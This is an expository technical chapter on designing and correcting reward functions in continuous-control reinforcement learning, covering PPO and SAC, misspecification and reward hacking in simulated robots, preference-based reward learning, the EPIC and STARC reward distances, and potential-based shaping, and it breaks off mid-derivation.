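# Reward specification and correction in continuous-control reinforcement learning

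## Rewards in continuous control and how they miss the intended task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the agent receives after every action, computed by a formula that people choose. In continuous control, the actions are real numbers rather than choices from a fixed list, such as the torque on each joint of a robot, the angle of a steering wheel, or the insulin dose from a pump. As Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, part of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that a designer need not know how to solve the task, only how to rate attempts at it. This freedom also causes problems, because training favours whatever behaviour the formula rewards, and a formula that looks like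 a fair description of the task often rewards something else.

### The decision process, on one robot arm

In a simple reaching task, a robot arm must bring its gripper to a target. At each time step the agent observes a state $s$, here the joint angles, joint speeds and target position, and chooses an action $a$, a list of torques, one per joint. Physics or a simulator then produces the next state $s'$ according to the transition function, which may involve chance. The reward function $r(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to the step. An obvious choice for the arm is the negative of the distance from gripper to target, minus a small penalty for torque. A policy $\pi$, usually a neural network, maps what the agent observes to an action. The states, actions, transition function and reward function, together with a distribution of starting states and a discount factor, make up a Markov decision process.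 "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action and not on earlier history.

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The return of an episode is the discounted sum

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Roy gives a rule of thumb that the agent effectively looks $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so $\gamma = 0.99$ means about 100 steps. For an arm that receives 50 commands a second, that is two seconds.

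A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. Suppose the gripper starts half a metre from the target and the reward is minus the distance in metres. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that never moves the gripper receives $-0.5$ at every step forever, so the starting state has value $-50$. If the policy instead moves the gripper to the target at constant speed over 50 steps and keeps it there, the value is about $-11$. A second kind of value function, $q(s,a)$, gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The advantage of the action is $q(s,a)$ minus the value of $s$, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average.

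In a game with four buttons, an agent can compute $q$ for each button and press the best one, but an agent controlling a robot arm has infinitely many torques to compare. Dividing each joint's torque into levels does not help much, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of joints. Ten levels on each of seven joints gives ten million actions. Algorithms for continuous control therefore usually train a policy network directly and use value functions to guide its training.

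### The standard simulators

Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulation, and a few test beds turn up again and again.

- MuJoCo is a physics engine. Its standard tasks include Hopper (a one-legged robot), HalfCheetah (a running one) and Reacher, which is the arm example almost exactly.
- Meta-World puts a simulated robot arm through tabletop jobs such as pressing a button, opening a drawer or inserting a peg.
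- HumanoidBench has a simulated humanoid robot walk, crawl and handle objects with its whole body.
- Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, such as hammering a nail or opening a door.

### How PPO and SAC use the reward

Most research in this field uses one of two learning algorithms, which handle rewards differently enough that a method for changing the reward may work with one but not the other.

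Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from data that the current policy has just produced. In each round, it runs the policy for a fixed number of steps and uses the rewards and a learned value function to estimate the advantage of every action taken. It then makes several passes over this batch, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any action's probability more than, say, 20% from its value at the start of the round. PPO then discards the batch and collects another. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and $-0.39$ with neither clipping nor any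 other penalty on large updates.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it also learns from actions that older versions of the policy took. Its replay buffer stores past transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. A network called the critic learns to estimate $q$ from random samples of this buffer, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates. SAC maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, which keeps the agent exploring. If the weight on entropy is fixed, multiplying every reward by ten therefore changes the balance between doing the task and acting randomly, even though it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward.

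If someone changes the reward during training, PPO's next batch uses only the new reward. SAC's replay buffer still holds transitions, commonly up to a million, with rewards computed from the old formula, and the critic keeps learning from them. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this mismatch and cautions that on-policy learners avoid the outdated buffer but still face a changing objective, since their value estimates reflect the old reward.

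### Why continuous control is sensitive to the reward

The most faithful reward for the arm might be 1 when the gripper touches the target and 0 otherwise. But an untrained policy applies roughly random torques, which almost never bring the gripper to the target. Batch after batch contains only zero rewards, so every advantage is zero and the policy gets no signal for how to improve. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of systems that use language models to write reward code, explains that a completion flag expresses the goal well but may be too sparse to learn from, while a denser reward is easier to learn from but more likely to favor behavior other than the intended task.

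Designers usually respond by adding terms. A reward for lifting a cube might include separate weighted terms for reaching it, raising it and holding it. Roy notes that the effect of changing such a sum is hard to foresee, because rewards accumulate over time, discounting reweights them, and the terms compete. For example, suppose an arm earns 5 points for touching a target, which ends the episode, and 0.1 points for every step it spends hovering nearby. At $\gamma = 0.99$, hovering forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ points, twice the value of touching the target, so the best policy never touches it. If the designer changes only the discount factor, to $\gamma = 0.9$, hovering forever is worth 1 point and the best policy touches the target at once.

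A body with many joints, receiving new real-valued commands many times a second, can satisfy a reward formula in ways nobody anticipated. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, list agents that exploit bugs in their simulated environment among the common failures. An early bicycle-riding agent circled endlessly to collect reward for progress. Such failures can also occur without a bug. HumanoidBench supplies its own rewards for walking and crawling, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the score that counts as success. Human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both co-authors, so the ratings alone would be weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from two hand-scripted policies that earned comparable reward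 by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place. Because these policies were scripted rather than learned, they show that the reward itself favours such behaviour.

### True reward, proxy reward and benchmark score

People often use "the reward" for three different quantities. The true reward would express everything the designer wants, such as a robot arm reaching its target promptly without hitting anything on the way. Usually nobody can write it down in full, so the agent trains on a formula called the proxy reward instead. The benchmark score is the measure researchers use to grade the finished policy, and it can differ from both. In MuJoCo's Reacher task, for instance, the environment's built-in reward is the negative of the distance to the target, minus a control cost, while *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* grades policies by their final distance to the target.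 A policy that swings the arm wildly and then stops in the right place could score well on that measure but might still be unsafe to use near people.

Experiments on bad rewards need a true reward for comparison, so researchers choose a function to serve as one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) train each agent on a proxy and then evaluate it on a second written function, which they treat as the true reward. Each of their nine proxies has one of three flaws. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations in the wrong proportions, as when the arm's reward penalizes torque too lightly. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as the position of the wrist instead of the gripper. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small a domain, for example by counting collisions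 on only one half of the table. This set-up makes failures measurable, but a method that does well has only recovered the chosen function, which may or may not capture what people want.

### The reward design problem and misspecification

If the reward is only a means of producing good behaviour, choosing it becomes an optimisation problem of its own. Singh, Lewis and Barto posed it in 2009 by separating the reward that the agent learns to maximise from the fitness by which the designer judges the result. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the reward design problem is to find

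$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

- $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, for instance every weighted sum of distance, torque and contact force.
- $R$ is one candidate from that set.
- $M$ is the environment: the arm, its physics and its starting positions.
- $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that comes out when a particular learning procedure trains in $M$ on $R$.
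- $F$ is the fitness, a number that grades this policy. If the arm succeeds in eight of ten test episodes, $F$ might be 0.8.
- $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, since two training runs on the same reward can end in different policies.
- $R^*$ is a candidate with the highest average fitness. The symbol $\in$ allows for ties.

Because the formula includes the learning procedure, the best reward to train on need not be the fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto demonstrated this with simulated agents that had hunger and thirst. They trained an agent under each of many candidate rewards and kept the reward whose agent accumulated the most fitness over its lifetime. Such an exhaustive search is feasible only for small problems, because every evaluation of $F$ requires a full training run.

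Misspecification is a narrower idea. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $r$, and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ for a policy that is optimal under the proxy $\hat r$. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call $\hat r$ misspecified in a given environment if

$$J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r}) < J_r(\pi^*_r)$$

A proxy fails when its best policy does worse on the true reward than the best achievable policy. A proxy can differ from the true reward and still pass. For example, doubling every reward does not change the best policy. The hovering bonus fails at $\gamma = 0.99$ if the designer wants a touch, because its best policy never touches anything.

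The two definitions can disagree about the same reward. The bare success flag is perfectly specified, but it solves the design problem badly if the learner never finds the target. A misspecified reward can score well for a while, because a weak or briefly trained learner may not discover the loophole. With more training, the learner may begin reward hacking, which means earning high proxy reward through behaviour that scores poorly on the true reward, and the fitness can fall.

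### Learning a reward from preferences

People who cannot write the true reward can often still say which of two attempts they like better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such judgements into something a program can fit. It assumes that the probability of preferring trajectory $\tau_1$ to trajectory $\tau_2$ depends only on the difference between their returns:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))}}$$

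Suppose a candidate reward gives one recording of the arm a return of $-3$ and another a return of $-5$. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that a person will choose the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. Equal returns would give 50%. A program learns the reward by adjusting it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. It is about 0.13 if the person picks the first recording and 2.13 if they pick the second, so unexpected choices change the reward much more than expected ones.

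The formula uses only the difference between the two returns, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, and many different rewards can explain the same answers equally well. The model also assumes that people compare attempts by their returns, with random errors, which may poorly describe a tired person watching robot videos. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this question in their experiments by drawing the preference labels from a Bradley–Terry model. This isolates the performance of the learning method, but it also favors the method, because its assumption about how the labels are generated is exactly correct.

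### Three contrasts between ways of setting a reward

The many methods for writing and correcting rewards differ along three lines.

A reward is static if its rule is fixed before training starts and dynamic if someone or something revises the rule after training has begun. A reward equal to the negative distance between a robot arm and its target is static, even though its value changes as the arm moves. Halving the torque penalty once the arm succeeds half the time makes the reward dynamic. Bahrpeyma makes this distinction for shaping terms, which are extra rewards added to the task reward to guide learning, and also counts a bonus that fades on a schedule as dynamic. The distinction also applies to a reward that somebody replaces entirely.

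A reward correction can come from stated knowledge or from data. An engineer who knows how much force a human arm can bear may write a penalty for exceeding it, and a colleague can read that penalty and dispute it. Alternatively, a program can fit the correction to preferences, demonstrations or logged episodes, in which case its quality depends on what those records contain.

The causal contrast is between a reward that tracks what causes success and one that tracks only what tends to accompany it. Suppose people prefer clips in which the arm reaches the target, and in most of those clips the elbow is also high. A reward fitted to their choices may then favor a high elbow. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) is named for this problem. Such a reward can work well enough until training produces policies that raise the elbow and ignore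 the target.

Logged data can also mislead when there is a confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both the recorded actions and their outcomes. For example, a human operator might slow the arm whenever the target sits on a slippery surface, which the robot's sensors cannot detect. Slippery targets are also harder to grasp, so slow approaches are associated with failure in the log. A reward learned naively from that log would penalise slowing down, even though it helped. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) presents a version of this problem in MuJoCo's Hopper. The agent that generates the data sees all 11 numbers describing the robot's state, while the learner sees all but the angle of the thigh joint. SAC with the restricted view reached less than half the performance of SAC with the full view, and values that a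 standard offline method had learned from the better-informed agent's data did not close the gap.

A method can be static or dynamic, draw on data or knowledge, and target causes or correlates, in any combination. Juliani and colleagues compute a shaping term from logged data before the agent starts to learn online, and they correct for confounders as they do so, which makes their method static, data-based and causal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeatedly revise a hand-written proxy using preferences over what the latest policy did. Their method is dynamic and data-based, but it doesn't guard against correlates. A designer who watches the arm hover and deletes the hovering bonus has made a dynamic correction that is based on knowledge and targets the cause. However, using knowledge doesn't guarantee that a reward targets the cause. Rewarding a grasping arm for being close to the object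 is static and based on common sense, but closeness usually accompanies a grasp without producing one.

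## Writing a fixed reward and checking it against intent

Most rewards for simulated robots are weighted sums of a few kinds of term. Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026), in *Planning for Change*, trained an arm to push a block to a goal with one of the shorter ones:

$$r = -d_1 - d_2 + 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[d_2 \le 0.05]$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance from gripper to block and $d_2$ is the distance from block to goal, both in metres. The last term adds 2 points for every step that the block is within 5 cm of the goal. Only $d_2$ measures the outcome the designers want. They include the $d_1$ term because an arm that never touches the block never learns to push it.

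### The parts of a reward

A longer example comes from a four-legged robot, the Go1, which must stay standing near a fixed point while random shoves push it away. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, published its reward. A language model wrote the code, but the terms are ones that engineers commonly write by hand, and together they cover all the usual parts:

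- **Goal terms** pay for being in the desired state. The Go1 earns up to 4 points a step for holding its body upright and up to 4 for being at the point.
- **A progress term** pays for getting closer. Each centimetre that the robot gains in a step earns 0.8 points and each centimetre lost costs 0.8, with a cap of 2 points either way.
- **Effort and smoothness penalties** subtract a little for motor torque and for abrupt changes from one action to the next.
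- **A success bonus** adds up to 2 points a step very close to the point.
- **Termination** ends the episode when the robot tips too far. The fall costs 20 points, and every step survived earns 0.3.

The importance of each term depends on how much it contributes over a whole episode. A Go1 standing upright on the point earns about 11 points a step. Jaswal and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.97$, so standing there forever is worth about $11/0.03$, or 370 points. A fall ends the episode and forfeits all of that, which is far more than the explicit penalty of 20. Deleting the penalty would therefore hardly change the task, but letting the episode continue after a fall would change it a great deal.

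Termination can also encourage the agent to end an episode early if the reward is negative at every step. In the reaching task with a reward of minus the distance, moving the gripper steadily to the target earned about $-11$. If hitting the table ended the episode, an arm that hit it on the first step would earn about $-0.5$, so the best policy would be to crash immediately. If the reward is positive at every step, the agent will instead try to prolong the episode.

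The Go1's progress term shows how one weight can depend on another. If the robot stands 10 cm from the point, walking back earns 8 points from this term whether it takes four steps or forty. The incentive to hurry comes from the goal terms and the success bonus, which together give about 3.5 points less per step at 10 cm than at the point. Because the progress term is capped, lunging 10 cm away in a single step would lose only 2 points, and walking back in four steps would still earn 8. The robot would lose roughly 10 points of other reward while away from the point, which outweighs this gain, but with half the weight on position, the lunge would be a net gain. A real Go1 probably couldn't lunge that fast, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

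### A tracking reward with three widths

Jaswal and colleagues also published a reward for the Panda, a seven-joint arm whose gripper must follow a target moving along a looping path. An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the average distance stays below 2 cm. The main part of the reward is

$$0.6\,e^{-\frac12(d/0.02)^2} + 0.3\,e^{-\frac12(d/0.05)^2} + 0.1\,e^{-\frac12(d/0.15)^2}$$

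where $d$ is the distance from gripper to target in metres. Each term is a bell curve with its peak at zero distance, and the curves have widths of 2, 5 and 15 cm. Small extra terms reward moving in step with the target and penalise large or jerky commands.

| Distance | 2 cm curve | 5 cm curve | 15 cm curve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 cm | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
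| 2 cm | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 5 cm | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 10 cm | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 20 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

At 20 cm, only the widest curve contributes to the reward. Without it, the reward would be nearly flat there, and an untrained arm would get no signal about which way to move. The middle curve takes over at around 10 cm. The narrowest curve encourages precision, because with only the other two, an arm 2 cm away would already receive 94% of the maximum reward and gain little by moving closer.

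In the block-pushing reward, moving the block a centimetre closer adds 0.01 points at any distance, apart from the jump of 2 at the 5 cm line. Pushing it from 4 cm to the exact goal adds 0.04 points to a reward of almost 2 per step, which suits a task that counts anything within 5 cm as success. For the Panda, by contrast, closing one centimetre adds about 0.004 points at 20 cm, 0.02 at 10 cm and 0.18 at 2 cm, so most of the incentive lies near the success threshold.

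However, the bell curves flatten out far from the target, so a large error gets almost as much reward as a medium one. Because the task is graded on average distance, an arm that fails can score higher than one that succeeds. An arm that always trails the target by 1.9 cm averages 0.76 points a step and succeeds. One that tracks it perfectly for 80% of the episode and trails by 12 cm for the rest averages 0.82 points but fails, because its average distance is 2.4 cm. The small extra terms don't reverse this order. A plain distance reward would order the two correctly, but it would reward precision close to the target less.

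The search that produced the reward tried 30 candidates and scored each on three training runs. Policies trained with the winning candidate succeeded in 67% of episodes, but the figure fell to 45% when Jaswal and colleagues retrained them on ten new random seeds. The highest of 30 noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. The search also designed the policy's inputs along with the reward, and a different reward, evolved for the simulator's raw state, reached 70% after retraining. The 45% therefore measures the reward, the inputs and PPO together, rather than the reward alone.

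### Whether a reward needs a velocity penalty

Engineers often penalise speed out of habit. In classical optimal control, penalising velocity encourages smooth motion and helps the numerical solver. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning needs this penalty for stabilisation, which means bringing a system to a target configuration and holding it there. "Zeroth-order" refers to positions and angles, and "first-order" to their velocities.

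A reward can favour braking without mentioning speed. Take a toy system from their paper, in which position $q$ and velocity $v$ change by

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t$$

and the reward is $-q_t^2$. The best action turns out to be $a = -q - 2v$. Starting at $q = 1$ and at rest, the agent pushes with $-1$, moves with velocity $-1$, pushes back with $+1$, and arrives at $q = 0$ at a standstill. It brakes because overshooting would lower later rewards. In terms of advantages, the reward for the current position is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels out, and only the effect on future positions remains. But the formula for the best action contains $v$, so the policy must be able to observe velocity.

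Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on seven simulated tasks: four pendulum systems, a quadcopter, a Franka arm and a humanoid. The reward was a position term minus $\beta$ times a squared-velocity term. They varied $\beta$ and ran five random seeds per setting. A trial succeeded only if the system was close to the target and moving slowly at the same moment. With no velocity penalty ($\beta = 0$), success rates ranged from 87% to 100%, and the average longest hold ranged from 6.7 to 14.9 seconds. Large penalties made performance worse, and at the highest weight tested, two pendulum systems never succeeded and the humanoid's hold fell from 6.7 seconds to 0.09.

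The damage seems to come largely from rare, very fast movements. Their squared speeds produce very large negative returns, which dominate the value network's training. In a single-seed comparison with $\beta = 1$, capping the squared-velocity term at 4 increased one pendulum system's hold time from 0.02 to 5.7 seconds.

When velocity was hidden from the policy, one double pendulum still passed through the upright position in 99.5% of trials, but the time it stayed there fell from 8.9 seconds to 0.02. A force that depends only on position acts like a spring, and without friction a mass on a spring never settles. Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this for smooth policies without memory. Hiding velocity hurt the arm and the humanoid much less, probably because the arm's built-in joint controllers and the humanoid's contact with the ground already absorb energy.

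An important exception is that a velocity penalty can make up for an incomplete description of the goal. A seven-joint arm can hold its gripper still while its elbow swings. When the reward specified only the gripper's position and orientation, the arm reached the right pose but kept drifting, and its joints were slow enough to pass the speed check in only 9% of time steps. Specifying a target angle for every joint raised this to 76%. Adding a tiny velocity penalty instead, $\beta = 0.001$, worked about as well. This is a reason to look for gaps in the goal description before adding a penalty.

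The evidence is limited to simulated second-order systems, in which forces set accelerations, and to PPO policies without memory. The tasks involved only reaching and holding. A designer who wants an arm to move slowly near people for safety still has to account for speed in the reward or in a separate constraint.

### How people tune rewards, and what goes wrong

Controlled comparisons like that one are unusual. Designers more often write a reward, train a policy, watch it and adjust the weights. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

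Booth and colleagues then studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a grid world based on the hunger-and-thirst agents of Singh, Lewis and Barto. Food and water lie in different corners, the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its benchmark score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, and ranked the rewards by benchmark score. The rankings from different set-ups were largely uncorrelated. They call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative in the set-up used to design it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of set-ups.

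People made the same mistake when Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could, choosing the reward, algorithm and settings themselves. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward to their algorithm and settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task. Many had scored each situation separately and forgotten that the agent maximizes the total. Suppose being fed earns 1 point, being hungry but not thirsty earns 0.9, and being both hungry and thirsty earns 0. These scores look reasonable individually, but if food and water are four steps apart, the best policy is to stay by the water, drink and never eat. That averages about 0.8 points a step, while walking back and forth to eat averages about 0.7.

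The experts failed on a small grid with six discrete actions, where the whole reward fits on one line. That setting is very different from a robot arm, but the hovering arm shows that continuous tasks share the problem, since changing only the discount factor changed its best policy.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published rewards from 19 papers on driving. All the researchers who described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for rewards, only one of which, a search for loopholes, requires trained policies. Most of the rewards failed the first three checks.

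The first check looks for unsafe shaping, meaning terms that reward a way of driving rather than its outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Of the 19 papers reviewed, 13 used shaping. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving erratically. The recommended remedy is to define the true reward separately from any shaping term and report both returns.

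For the second check, a designer takes two trajectories, chosen so that people agree on which is better, and computes whether the better one has the higher return. The Panda reward fails this check when the two trajectories are those of the steady arm and the lapsing arm.

The third concerns risk. Suppose a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash $-50$. A trip with crash probability $p$ has an expected return of $10(1-p) - 50p$, which equals zero at $p = 1/6$. Driving therefore scores higher than parking even if one trip in seven ends in a crash. Few people would accept that risk, though $-50$ may have looked severe to the person who chose it.

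The remaining checks cover loopholes that trained policies exploit, outcomes the reward omits, outcomes it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and missing details such as the discount factor or termination rule. Knox and colleagues treat the last four of the eight as warnings rather than proof of a fault. The checks take little effort, but most depend on someone thinking of the right trajectory or the missing outcome, so a reward that passes may still have a flaw.

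### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A more systematic check compares the whole reward with a reference. Subtracting one formula from the other won't do, because rewards with very different numbers can rank all policies identically. According to a theorem that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take as their starting point, this happens exactly when two rewards differ only by some combination of three changes:

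- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in some function of the state and so shifts all returns from a given starting state equally;
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. If a push topples a block half the time, paying 2 points for toppling it and 0 otherwise comes to the same, on average, as paying 1 either way.

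A good measure of distance between reward functions should ignore changes that preserve the ranking of policies, and no others. EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, ignores two such changes, potential shaping and positive rescaling. It converts each reward to a standard form by averaging over random states and actions, and computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for rewards that differ only in these two ways and 1 for opposite rewards. EPIC doesn't use the transition function, which makes it convenient when the physics is unknown, but it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy the same way.

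STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, handles the third change as well. One version picks any fixed policy, such as random actions, and replaces the reward of each action with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\right] - V(s)$$

where $V$ is that policy's value function and the average runs over the next states $S'$ that can follow. This is the advantage of the action. Potential-based shaping cancels out of it, and averaging over next states removes the third change. STARC then divides each converted reward by its overall size, which removes the scale, and measures the distance between the results.

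STARC distances improve on EPIC by giving a guarantee in both directions. If the STARC distance between the true reward and a proxy is small, a policy change that doesn't lower the proxy return can lower the true return by at most a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable true returns. If the distance is large, some such change lowers the true return by a large fraction of that gap. Skalse and colleagues proved this for environments with finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm's states and actions are continuous. The guarantee also contains a constant that depends on the environment, so a designer can't tell from a distance of, say, 0.2 alone how much true return could be lost.

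In small random environments, across 49,152 pairs of rewards, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the true return lost, against 0.78 for EPIC. On the continuous Reacher task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate distances from samples. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly. A shaped copy of the true reward was nearest at 0.90, followed by a reward with a second, decoy target at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the negated true reward at 1.71. But the shaped copy's distance should have been exactly 0. Sampling noise can only increase the distance, so the estimates can be used to rank candidate rewards but not to certify one as safe.

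Both measures also need a reference reward, which a designer who is writing a proxy doesn't have.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient replaces the reference reward with a person's judgement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced it as a score for how well a reward, together with its discount factor, reproduces someone's ranking of trajectories. The person may also rank gambles between trajectories, in which case the reward ranks them by expected return. For every pair that the person has compared, one checks whether the reward puts the pair in the same order. The coefficient is

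$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $Q$ the number in the opposite order. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ pairs that tie only for the person. The result runs from $-1$ for a reversed ranking to 1 for perfect agreement, and statisticians know it as Kendall's tau-b.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with the driving returns used above. They add a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, which has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$.

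| Option | Return | Reward's rank | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% safe trip, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on the pair of parking and the gamble. There are no ties, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, about 0.67. If the reward had scored parking and the gamble equally, that pair would be a tie instead of a disagreement, and the coefficient would be $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, about 0.91.

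The low score shows which pair to fix. Changing the return of a crash to $-100$ makes the gamble worth $-1$, which is less than parking, and raises the coefficient to 1. But under the new reward, a trip with a 5% chance of a crash is still worth 4.5, well above parking. The coefficient doesn't account for that trip because nobody had ranked it.

Like the distances, the coefficient does not change when the reward is multiplied by a positive constant. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, provided that the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise the shaping term could shift one return more than the other and reverse their order.

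In a user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, using an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when shown only the formulas and the ranking, 93% when also shown the coefficient, and 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. Their mental workload ratings fell from 3.2 to below 2 on a seven-point scale. They also decided faster on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant and the timing excluded the work of producing the ranking.

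The gain in accuracy is large for such a small study, but the set-up contributed to it. The "expert" was the benchmark score, which produced a perfectly consistent ranking, and participants only had to choose between finished rewards rather than write one.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the task. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200. A racing simulator needed more. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used up to 400 preferences and found that the coefficient reliably predicted which trained agents the judge would prefer only when the set was large enough. The project's reward search collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help.

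The choice of trajectories matters as much as their number. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied behaviour, such as trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. A ranking that included both the steady Panda arm and the lapsing one would expose the flaw in that reward, but the reward would score perfectly if the ranked arms differed only in their steady distance from the target. The coefficient also measures only order, so it doesn't show whether an agent could learn from the reward. A success flag, for example, could score well and still be too sparse to train on.

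## Adding a fixed shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it find the goal, they added a reward for riding towards it but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On a circle with a 20-metre radius, a rider gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other half. Because riding away was not penalised, the agent gained reward on every lap.

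### Charging for lost ground

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known failures of reward shaping arise because the shaping term lacks a particular form. In that form, the designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to success. The shaping term for a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

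$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

and the agent trains on the task reward plus $F$. Moving to a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a short track. In a version of his example, the track has four positions in a row, followed by the goal. Each move between positions costs 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$). A one-sided bonus adds 3 points to every forward move. The alternative is to set a potential of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four positions and 9 at the goal, so that moving forward between positions adds 3 points and moving back subtracts 3.

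Suppose the bicycle makes a detour of one move forward and one move back. Without shaping, it loses 2 points. With the one-sided bonus, it gains 2 points moving forward and loses 1 moving back, for a net gain of 1. With the potential, it gains 2 points moving forward and loses 4 moving back, for a net loss of 2, the same as without shaping.

| Behaviour | Task reward alone | With one-sided bonus | With potential |
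|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 10 detours, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 detours, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

With the one-sided bonus, the agent can collect unlimited reward by delaying its arrival at the goal. The potential-based term adds exactly 9 points to every row, so going straight to the goal remains best.

### Why the potentials cancel

The shaping terms in an episode, discounted like any other reward, add up to

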